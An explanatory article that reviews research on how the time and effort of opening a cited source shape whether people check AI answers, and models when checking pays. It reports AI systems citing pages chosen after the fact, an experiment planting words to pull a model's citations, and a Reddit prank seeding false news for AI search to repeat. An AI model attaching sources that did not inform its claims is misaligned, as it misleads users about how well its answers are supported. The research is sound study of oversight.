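# How the Cost of Checking the Original Source Shapes Human Verification of AI Claims

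## What checking an AI claim against its source involves

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often include links to web pages in their answers, as do the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. A reader can use these links to do a source check, which means opening the source (a document, dataset or record) and comparing it with a claim. A claim is a single statement that could be true or false on its own. The checking cost is the time, effort, money and access that the check requires. Reading the answer takes seconds. Checking it nearly always takes longer, and is sometimes impossible for the person who needs to do it.

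### One check, step by step

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's results page, over 40 days and compared their claims with the pages they linked to. One summary, from around the launch of NASA's Artemis II in spring 2026, included the statement "Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". But according to a linked page, the spacecraft "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit"; it would loop around the Moon and come back.

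To catch this error, a reader first has to notice that there is something to check. The sentence makes two claims, that the mission has a crew and that it orbits the Moon, and only the second is wrong. The median Overview contained 12 claims, most of them fine. Noticing takes attention, and a reader may miss the claim because a Moon mission that orbits the Moon sounds like something they already knew.

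The next step is finding the citation. The median Overview linked to eight pages. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine AI systems and found references in the text of all nine, with more in a sidebar in six and in a footer in five. The link beside a claim can also lead to a page that doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by users of four chatbots and found that, for a substantial share of claims, the support was in a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. A reader may therefore have to open several pages to check one claim.

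Opening a source usually takes one click. When it takes more, people often stop checking. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of the links collected from ten AI systems did not open. About 14% of the links in the Overviews led to social and video platforms, which often require a login. Paywalls blocked under 1% of the pages linked from the Overviews, but half of those searches were about sport, and a medical question is more likely to lead to a journal article that costs money.

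With the page open, the reader has to find the passage. Searching for "orbit" would work here, and some links make the browser jump to the right sentence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) incidentally provide a rough estimate of how long this step takes, from a study that asked people to judge AI answers about short popular-science articles. Participants with the full article took 45.8 seconds on average to reach a correct judgment, while those who saw only the three best-matching paragraphs took 33.0. The difference of about 13 seconds is roughly the time needed to find the passage in a short, plainly written text. Finding it in a long report or a court filing will take much longer.

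The search is hardest when no linked page supports the claim, because the reader has no supporting sentence to stop at. Another Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller, and no linked page mentioned AXS. A reader can search quickly for a distinctive name like that. But if the claim could be worded in many ways, the reader has to read every linked page to the end to be sure it isn't there.

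After finding the passage, the reader has to check its context. One Overview said the 2026 Oscars were expected to end at 10:30 p.m., but the linked page that contained that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Another page gave the show's usual length, so Xu and colleagues counted the claim as loosely supported. That seems fair, but a reader who checked only that the times matched would not have noticed the different year. Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, estimates in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that checking a figure takes about two minutes and reading around it perhaps ten. The source may also be in a language the reader doesn't know. DeepSeek's search engine often returns pages from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, and a reader who doesn't know Chinese would need a translation, probably from another machine.

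Comparing a claim with its source passage takes subject knowledge when the difference between them is technical. The Artemis reader, for example, has to know that looping around the Moon is not the same as orbiting it. Illingworth finds that the errors he now meets are mostly of this kind, with the summary turning a correlation into a cause. A reader who does not know the difference between the two will find the right paragraph and think it supports the claim.

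Last, the reader decides whether to accept the claim, reject it, correct it or leave it undecided. Even a clear mismatch can make a correct claim look wrong, because pages change. In the study of Overviews, fewer than half of the claims about climate topics matched their sources, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers captured them. Some of the mismatched claims were probably right when Google displayed them.

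At Illingworth's two minutes a claim, the median Overview would take 24 minutes to check.

### Existence, support and truth

Asking whether a citation is good combines three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A source supports a claim if a reader can find the same statement in it, whether or not the claim is true.

In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote in the summary that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The citation would pass a check that the paper exists but fail a check that it supports the claim, because the study did not cover memory and contains no such figure.

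Whether a source exists is the easiest of the three things to check, and software can do most of the checking. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If there is a copy, the page was real but has gone offline; otherwise the address was probably invented, although the archive is incomplete. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links from the ten systems they studied, all since superseded, had likely never existed. Amani and colleagues later sorted links in a similar way and put the share at 1% to 2%. Invented sources are becoming the smaller problem, and the larger one is harder to check with software.

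The question of whether a source supports a claim has its own research tradition. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human annotators follow written guidelines to judge whether a source supports a machine-written statement. Annotators can judge a statement to be supported even if the source is wrong.

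A claim can match its source and still be false. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott describes finding the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company incorporated by a Texas businessman he was investigating. The site advertised more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs. But Elliott had spent weeks in court and registry records, which suggested that the man was struggling to fund a single project. The site's claims were made up. An AI answer that repeated the employee count and linked to the site would still pass a source check.

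A claim can also be true when its source doesn't support it. The Coachella claim was unsupported, but AXS may well have been selling the tickets. Sometimes it is unclear whether the sources support a claim. One Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, and one linked page agreed while another gave 2023.

So a source check settles existence and support. It settles truth only as far as the source deserves belief.

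### Three things people do instead

The quickest check is to ask a second chatbot, but if it doesn't open the cited page, its agreement doesn't show what the page says. The second chatbot may not even be independent of the first. DuckDuckGo's AI search tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, so a reader who uses it to confirm an answer from ChatGPT may be consulting a closely related model. Asking a chatbot to quote the exact sentence behind each claim is more useful, because the reader can then look for that sentence in the source. Illingworth does this routinely, but he warns that the chatbot can invent the quotation too.

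Looking for other pages that agree with a claim helps test whether it is true, not whether the cited source supports it, and the result depends on where those pages got their information. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers reported that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts that members of a Reddit forum had been posting the story of Vance's death to get AI systems to pick it up, and that the search tool muddled what it gathered. A reader who looked for a second page on Vance's death could have found many, all from the same prank. Elliott learned more from finding nothing when he searched for the oil company's chief executive and technology chief.

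Judging a claim by its plausibility takes no effort, and people rely on it heavily. The 12 students Ouyang and Narechania observed seldom clicked a reference and often simply agreed with the answer. But a language model produces plausible-sounding text, so its errors tend to sound plausible too, and this kind of judgment is likely to miss them. A precise figure like 27% even makes a sentence seem already checked.

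### How an AI system produces an answer with citations

A language model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text during training, and it can answer many questions from those patterns alone. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, which is roughly the model's memory. A system with web search also gives the model documents to use, an arrangement usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

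The first step is deciding whether to search. Amani and colleagues report that, given the same 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If the model searches, it rewrites the user's question as short queries. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT issued about three queries per prompt, and its search engine returned about 14 addresses for each query, or about 43 per prompt. The model then writes its answer with both the retrieved material and its own memory available, and cites a few of the pages in the text. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the addresses it received.

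A model may take a claim from a page it retrieved but didn't cite. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had their support in such pages, so a reader who opens every link in the answer still won't find it. A claim may also come from the model's memory. At least 15% to 20% of claims matched none of the retrieved pages, and an automated grader scored those claims lower for factual accuracy (2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, against 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported). In Google's AI Overviews, 11% of claims lacked support in the linked pages.

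Some systems write the whole answer before searching for pages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a model can do much the same even when it already has the documents. For example, it may answer from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin and then look for a passage to cite. It may pick one that names the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife, because both contain the word "Berlin". They call this post-rationalization. In their terms, a citation is correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful only if the page also helped to produce it.

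*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this with a small open model. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the Batman episode, even though the Ledger passage was still there. The planted words drew the citation away for 9% to 15% of claims across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set built from other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, with a much larger model and without the comparison runs that Khan and Bhuyan added. Both experiments measure how easily a doctored passage attracts a citation, which is not quite the same as the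 share of everyday citations that are unfaithful.

Faithfulness hardly matters to a reader checking one claim, who only needs to know whether the page supports it. It matters more to someone who checks three of twelve citations, finds that they support their claims, and trusts the other nine. If the model attached those three by matching words, their accuracy is weaker evidence that the other nine are accurate.

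### Overreliance, underreliance and detection rate

People who check can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting an AI claim that is wrong; underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Older research on automation calls them misuse and disuse. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven right and three wrong, and a reader rules on each:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
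| Claim is right | 6 | 1 (underreliance) | 7 |
| Claim is wrong | 2 (overreliance) | 1 (detection) | 3 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong claims that the reader accepts, here two of three, or 67%. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the reader identifies as wrong, here one of three, or 33%. These two rates add up to 100% only because this reader had to accept or reject every claim; a wrong claim left undecided would count towards neither. The underreliance rate is the share of right claims that the reader rejects, here one of seven, or 14%.

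Overall accuracy hides most of this. The reader in the table judged seven of ten claims correctly, but someone who accepted all ten without opening a source would have scored the same, with a detection rate of zero. Irons and colleagues used the same mix in their experiment, with 30% of the answers wrong on average, and reported accuracy on the wrong answers separately. They defined "wrong" relative to the article, so their figures measure how well people judge support. Scoring the same people against the facts of the world could give different numbers wherever an article was mistaken.

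## How to measure whether people open the source

Researchers count traces that a source check might leave, mostly clicks, because they can't watch checks directly across millions of searches. They collect this evidence in four ways. Browsing logs record which pages people visit in everyday life. They cover a great many searches but don't show what the person wanted or believed. Randomized field experiments change the search page for only some participants, so researchers can see what the change caused. In laboratory tasks, researchers set the question and follow every mouse movement, but participants know they are in a study and usually have nothing at stake. Surveys can cover people's reasons and checks that leave no trace on a computer, but people misremember what they did and are poor judges of what they would do.

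### Wikipedia before chatbots

Readers rarely clicked on citations even before AI-written text was common. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in spring 2019. They clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. Readers clicked on none of the links to 93% of the 24 million distinct web addresses in the references during that period. They more often hovered over a footnote, which opens a small box showing the reference, and did so on 1.4% of page views.

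Many of those clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. When Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones on similar topics, readers of the short articles clicked more than twice as often (0.68% against 0.27%). Lower-quality articles also drew more clicks. The likely reason is that readers open a reference when the article doesn't tell them what they want to know. References about births, deaths and marriages were also popular, and someone who opens an obituary probably wants to read it rather than confirm a date.

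There is some evidence that ease of access affected whether readers clicked. On science and technology pages, references containing the words "free" or "pdf" got more clicks, and references to JSTOR, a library of journals that mostly require a subscription, got fewer. The analysis compared clicked and unclicked references on the same page, so differences between readers can't explain the result. But the wording of a reference predicted clicks only slightly better than chance, so access can have had only a small effect.

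Piccardi and colleagues also excluded everyone who had edited Wikipedia during the study, the people most likely to check references carefully. A click rate that does Wikipedia little harm could be a bigger problem for a chatbot. When an editor corrects a Wikipedia sentence, every later reader sees the correction, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

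### Search pages with an AI summary

The best-known figures on AI summaries come from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which followed 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also stopped browsing more often after seeing an Overview (26% against 16%).

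The 1% is a rough figure. The tracking software recorded page addresses but not what was on the screen, so the researchers reran the searches on 10 and 11 April and assumed that Google had displayed much the same thing in March. They collected at most three cited links per Overview and looked only at the page each person visited next, which misses anyone who opened a fourth link or read an ordinary result before a cited page. The method could also overcount, because a click on an ordinary result that the Overview also cited would count as a click on a cited source. Correcting these errors might change the figure to 2% or 3%, but is very unlikely to bring it to 20%.

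The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret, because Google tends to write Overviews for longer searches and for questions. Perhaps people click less after such searches anyway. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they don't claim that the Overviews caused it.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, and for another 374 it removed any Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. In both groups, more than 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure.

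Over two weeks, in searches where Google had produced an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. In searches without an Overview, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), so the Overview almost certainly caused the difference. In Agarwal and Sen's latest figures, an Overview reduces clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and increases the share of searches without any such click by 34.5%. The reduction was larger among people over 37 and people more comfortable with AI tools. Clicks fell only when the Overview was at the top of the page, although Google chose the position and may put different kinds of answers lower down.

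The experiment shows that people who get a summary visit fewer of the pages it might have come from. The 39.8% should not be read as a fall in checking, because when the extension hides the Overview, there is no AI claim to check and people click because they still need an answer. Clicks on links inside the Overview are the closest to a source check, and they made up about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an Overview, it comes to about three clicks per 100 searches, not far from Pew's figure of one.

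The extension also measured what people did after clicking. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan they registered the day before the experiment began, lists the time spent on the clicked page and the bounce rate, which is the share of visitors who leave a website almost at once. Neither differed between the groups. Someone who opens a page to confirm one sentence would probably leave sooner than someone who came to read it, so the equal times don't suggest that summaries lead people to check sources, although a small number of people could have done so without noticeably changing the average.

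Counts of website visits seem to show a much smaller effect. Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and in most of Europe later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to compare visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German ones and by 4.82% relative to French ones. This average includes many people who never saw an Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google wrote Overviews for only some searches. Agarwal and Sen's figure covers only searches that produced an Overview, so the two results are compatible. Anyone quoting either figure should say which searches it covers.

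### Chatbots

Agarwal and Sen's extension sent every search by a third group, of 295 people, to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google, even though a whole AI Mode conversation counted as one search. But many in the group left the study or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

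The largest study of a chatbot, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), uses records from Comscore, which tracks web use on the computers of American households. It counts referrals, which are recorded visits to an outside website that began from a search page or an AI answer. Between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of about 62 million Google queries had at least one referral. Over those ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no referral from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

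A ChatGPT session in this study is one conversation without a break of more than an hour, so it can contain many questions, while a Google query is a single question. In July 2025 the records also covered individual messages to ChatGPT, and a referral followed 1.3% of them. The referral rate for sessions depended a lot on what people were doing at the time. It was 13.6% when the surrounding visits were to programming websites, 12.9% when they were to academic ones, and among the lowest when they were to encyclopedias and other reference sites.

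These figures are already dated. ChatGPT's web search was new at the start of the period, and OpenAI extended it in stages to people without an account. The monthly referral rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%. ChatGPT has since become a much bigger search service. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 report from OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. More of its answers now come with links, so the share of sessions with a referral may well be higher.

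Most people in these logs had no particular reason to check anything, but Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to study each AI answer and evaluate its accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references, and the rates of hovering over and clicking them stayed below 25% on all nine systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. With so few participants, the exact percentages mean little, and some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, were easy to judge from general knowledge. But the study suggests that telling people to judge accuracy is not enough to make them open sources.

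### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative UK sample for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

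Publishers want to show that AI is reducing their traffic, and low click rates would support that, so the sponsor's interest is unlikely to explain why the stated rates are so far above the recorded ones. Part of the gap arises because the survey was British and covered media links, while the logs are American and include conversations without any links. The rest is probably because people often don't do what they intend to do. Being asked about clicking also reminds people that they could click.

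The survey is more useful on trust. About a third of users feel no need to click when they completely distrust the source, and about the same share feel no need when they completely trust it. A browsing log shows only that neither group clicked, although the first has probably dismissed the claim and the second has probably accepted it. Reeves also reports that almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finish their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves takes this as evidence that habit makes people complacent, but people who are already content to stop at an AI answer may use AI Mode more often.

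| Evidence | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Click on a reference | Wikipedia page views | 0.29% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Next page is a cited source | Visits to Google pages with an Overview | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | Visit to an outside website | ChatGPT messages | 1.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Visit to an outside website | ChatGPT sessions | 5.4% |
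| Shi and colleagues | Visit to an outside website | Google queries | 31.1% |
| Reeves | Saying one would click a media link | ChatGPT users surveyed | 26% |

Every row has a different denominator, which alone can change a rate several times over. Even the share of Google searches that end without a click varies widely between sources. It was 72% for searches with an Overview in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* gives 38%, down from more than 45% at the start of 2025, citing the marketing software company Semrush. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives up to 68% for all US Google searches in early 2026, based on another company's data. A trend is believable only if its start and end figures come from the same source and were measured in the same way.

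### Why clicks and checks come apart

Many visits have nothing to do with checking. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a free photo editor and then opens one is simply using the answer. The share of referrals that go to online tools is 8.8 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for Google. Among the ChatGPT referrals whose page type Shi and colleagues could identify, 24.4% led to a homepage, which rarely contains the passage behind a specific claim.

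Some checks don't appear in click logs. Shi and colleagues counted only web pages, not document downloads, so their figures omit a lawyer who opens a cited court filing as a PDF. The figures also omit anyone whose browser doesn't report where the visit came from.

ChatGPT users often have no source to open. People use it to draft letters and do sums, and these sessions count towards the 5.4% just as sessions full of cited facts do. Amani and colleagues also found that ChatGPT answers many prompts without searching the web.

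Other people check an answer with a search engine instead of opening its source. In 79% of ChatGPT sessions, the household also used Google, Bing or Yahoo within half an hour before or after. Some of those searches must have been checks, but people use search engines all day, and a search made before the conversation can't have been a check on it. Shi and colleagues also found that households made about nine more conventional searches a week in the first four weeks after they began using ChatGPT regularly, on top of about 35, and fewer later on. New users may have been testing the chatbot against Google, or they may have started something like a job search that sent them to both. The records contain neither the prompts nor the text of the searches, so there is no way to tell which searches were checks.

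A missing click can also mean that the person already has what they need. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to watch video recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded. The judges found that 53.2% of searches without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of searches with a click had failed. Difficult sessions were overrepresented in the sample, so these rates don't describe everyday searching, but they do show that clicks alone are a poor measure of success. The judges counted a search as successful if the person seemed satisfied, so someone who believed a wrong answer and left would look the same to them as someone who read a right one.

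The same log can be consistent with very different rates of source checking, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 54 of 1,000 ChatGPT sessions include a visit to an outside website, which gives the familiar 5.4%. If only 400 of the sessions contained a link, and all the visits came from those, the rate among them is 13.5%. If half of the visits went to shops and tools, excluding them lowers the rate to about 7%. If people in another 20 of those 400 sessions checked a claim through a PDF or a new search, counting those sessions raises it to about 12%.

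### What a sound measurement would record

Researchers should first save the answer at the moment the person sees it, because running the search again a month later, as Pew had to, may produce a different answer with different links. They also need to know which claims had a link and whether the link was visible, since Google may display no sources on a phone until the reader taps "Show more". They can then count answers without links separately.

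The record should cover every route to a source, including previews, downloads, new searches and other tabs. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that records much of this for laboratory studies. It saves the text of Google's and Bing's AI summaries and a copy of the results page, and it logs scrolling, typing, copying, tab changes and the text under the cursor. He, Xia and colleagues have so far tried it only on scripted demonstration tasks, and it doesn't yet work with chatbots such as ChatGPT. It would also miss checks on another device or a call to a colleague, so researchers have to ask about those afterwards.

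Researchers need to know whether the relevant passage on the source page stayed on screen long enough to read, because someone who spends three seconds on a long report probably hasn't checked the claim.

Researchers also need to record what each person decided about the claim, because people who trust it completely and people who distrust it completely may both leave the source unopened. If researchers plant some claims that the linked source contradicts, they can calculate how often people detect the errors, both among those who opened the source and among those who didn't. To measure the effect of opening the source, they would have to randomly assign who gets easy access to it rather than just compare those two rates, because careful people open more sources and may also notice more errors without them.

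Studies should report results per person as well as per answer. If 5% of answers lead to a check, everyone may be checking one answer in 20, or one person in 20 may be checking everything. Three quarters of ChatGPT households recorded no referral in ten months, so the second is probably closer to the truth. This matters to someone who runs a team, because most of the team's work may go unchecked even when the average looks acceptable.

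Nobody can collect all of this from ordinary users, because the logs contain private searches and typed text. For this reason, He and colleagues designed their tool for sessions that a researcher starts and stops. A reasonable compromise is to study a few hundred people closely and use the results to interpret a much larger log. Hwang and colleagues do this with a model trained on the judges' decisions, which predicts search success from signals such as scrolling, time on the page and reworded searches. The same method could work for source checks if the judges labelled those instead.

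It would need a much more accurate model, though. For searches without a click, Hwang and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of 0.68, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing would give 0.50. Suppose a model correctly classified 68% of sessions with a check and 68% of those without, and people checked the source in two of every 100 sessions. It would flag about 33 of the 100 sessions, and only one or two of those would contain a check. A researcher who knew the error rates exactly could calculate the true rate of 2%. But if the researcher believed that the model wrongly flagged 31% of the sessions without a check, when it really flagged 32%, the estimate would be almost 5%.

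## When a check is worth its cost

Checking a source takes time that could go to something else, so whether to check depends partly on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Most claims in AI answers are correct, and some of the wrong ones do little harm. People who check the source in only two of every 100 sessions may therefore be right to skip the other 98, or they may be careless.

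### The rule

Suppose someone is about to use a claim and could check its source first. Let q be the chance that the claim is wrong, s the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from accepting a wrong claim, and c the checking cost. A person who accepts the claim unchecked loses q × L on average. A person who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + q × (1 − s) × L on average. Checking is cheaper when

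q × s × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose an analyst's time costs $30 an hour, 5% of claims are wrong, a check catches 85% of the wrong ones, and each wrong claim the analyst accepts costs $40 to fix. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.85 × $40 = $1.70, which equals the cost of 3.4 minutes of the analyst's time. A 45-second check, about what Irons and colleagues' participants needed with a short article in front of them, costs 37.5 cents and is worth doing. A 25-minute search through a long report costs $12.50 and is worth doing only if a wrong claim would cost more than about $294.

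The value of s is easy to overestimate. If a third of the wrong claims repeat a mistake in their source, s can't be higher than two thirds, however carefully the analyst reads. The rule also leaves out the right claims that an analyst rejects because of a check. If checking makes the analyst reject 2% of the right claims, and each of those was worth $5, every check costs about 10 cents more.

The analyst usually has a third choice that the rule ignores, which is to leave the claim out. Suppose that costs $1 because the finished work is slightly less useful. A three-minute check costs $1.50 and passes the rule, but its average cost rises to about $1.84 when the errors it would miss are included. That is less than the $2 cost of accepting the claim unchecked, but more than the cost of leaving it out. The 45-second check is still the best option, at about 72 cents. If a wrong claim would cost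 more than about $128, though, checking would be pointless, because the claim would be too risky to use even if it passed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents deciding whether to act on a stored memory. A check has no value if the possible loss is so small that the agent would act whatever the check showed, or so large that it would not act even after a confirmation.

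*PA-User* (2026) simulates a reader of AI-generated content who chooses among the same three options, accepting, verifying or discarding each item according to how far they trust it, how much is at stake and how much effort they have left. Remaining effort matters for real analysts too, since by evening they may be too tired to make a check that would have been worthwhile that morning.

One can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. In one of those 32, six of the seven models ran the test even though it cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

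### How a better model can let more errors through

Now suppose that a new model gets only 1% of claims wrong. The 45-second check prevents an average loss of 34 cents and still costs 37.5 cents, so the analyst stops checking. For every thousand claims, the results are:

| | Model errs 5%, analyst checks | Model errs 1%, analyst stops | Model errs 1%, analyst keeps checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 50 | 10 | 10 |
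| Undetected errors | 7.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Cost of checking | $375 | $0 | $375 |
| Loss from undetected errors | $300 | $400 | $60 |
| Total cost | $675 | $400 | $435 |

The model makes errors a fifth as often, but undetected errors rise from 7.5 to 10. The analyst is still $275 better off, because the time saved is worth $375 and the extra errors cost $100.

The analyst stops checking when q falls below c / (s × L), which is 1.1% here. As the rate drops past that threshold, the analyst goes from checking everything and letting through fewer than two errors per thousand claims to checking nothing and letting through 11. The new model's unchecked answers would contain fewer errors than the old model's checked ones only if the new model erred less than 0.75% of the time.

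This jump depends on the check being all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead treats checking as a search that a worker can stop at any time. If there is an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is s = 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. One more minute of checking then prevents an expected loss of (q × L / κ) × e^(−V/κ), with L measured in minutes of work. The worker should keep checking until this loss equals the minute spent. At that point the rate of undetected errors, q × e^(−V/κ), equals κ / L, which doesn't depend on the model's own error rate, q.

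A better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, until it is so good that checking stops. With the analyst's figures, κ is about 24 seconds and $40 is worth 80 minutes. The best checking time falls from 55 seconds per claim with the old model to 17 seconds with the new one, and about five errors per thousand get through with either model.

Lijo's assumption fits reading a draft for mistakes better than checking a source. To check a source, a reader has to open the page and find the passage before comparing anything, and 17 seconds may not be enough even for that. The all-or-nothing version is probably more accurate for source checks.

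In both versions, a better model can't leave the analyst worse off overall, because the analyst could always keep checking as before and suffer fewer errors. In practice, people sometimes get worse results. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged people's maths skills from their résumés using AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with the poorer one. Under the rule, this can happen only if the recruiters misjudged the AI or had little to lose from being wrong.

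### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose the analyst bears $10 of the $40 loss and a client bears the other $30. The analyst then has a reason to check only if q is above 4.4%, although a check is worth its cost to the two of them together whenever q is above 1.1%.

The analyst checks the old model's claims at an error rate of 5%, but stops when the model improves to 4%. Undetected errors then rise from 7.5 to 40 per thousand claims. The analyst's own costs fall from $450 to $400, but the client's losses rise from $225 to $1,200. The total rises from $675 to $1,600 because the analyst no longer checks the more accurate model.

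*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general case, in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result, while the employer has more to lose from a failure. In its model, AI makes workers who are good at spotting errors more valuable to the employer, and can make those who are bad at it less valuable. A more capable system can increase the number who become less valuable, because people who used to do the work themselves hand it over and barely check it. A small difference in ability may be enough to switch someone suddenly from one way of working to the other. Even the workers who barely check are doing what is best for themselves.

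Lijo works out what one such trade was worth, using another experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, a model now long out of date, handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The consultants saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. The time saved is worth the extra errors only if catching and undoing a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes, and a consultant's client would usually lose more than that.

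An employer could try to solve the problem by paying the analyst a bonus for each correct claim. Checking a claim then raises the expected bonus by q × s times its size. To make a 45-second check worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $8.82 when the model errs 5% of the time and $44 when it errs 1% of the time, which is more than the loss from a wrong claim. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every claim, because most are correct without checking. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

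Their remedy is to plant errors and pay the analyst a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of the claims contain a planted error, a bonus of $8.82 is enough to cover the analyst's cost of checking, however good the model is. The analyst earns it on about 4% of claims, so the employer pays an average of 37.5 cents per claim, the same as the cost of a check. When the model errs 4% of the time, each check prevents an average loss of $1.36, so the bonus is worth paying. It is not worth paying when the model errs 1% of the time. The scheme also fails if the analyst can tell planted errors from real ones.

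Yin and colleagues build on earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's partly AI-generated summary of that work, points out that an organisation may sensibly prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The organisation may also do better with a system that is predictably weak at certain tasks, since people then know which tasks to check.

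### Why a trip to the source looks like a poor use of time

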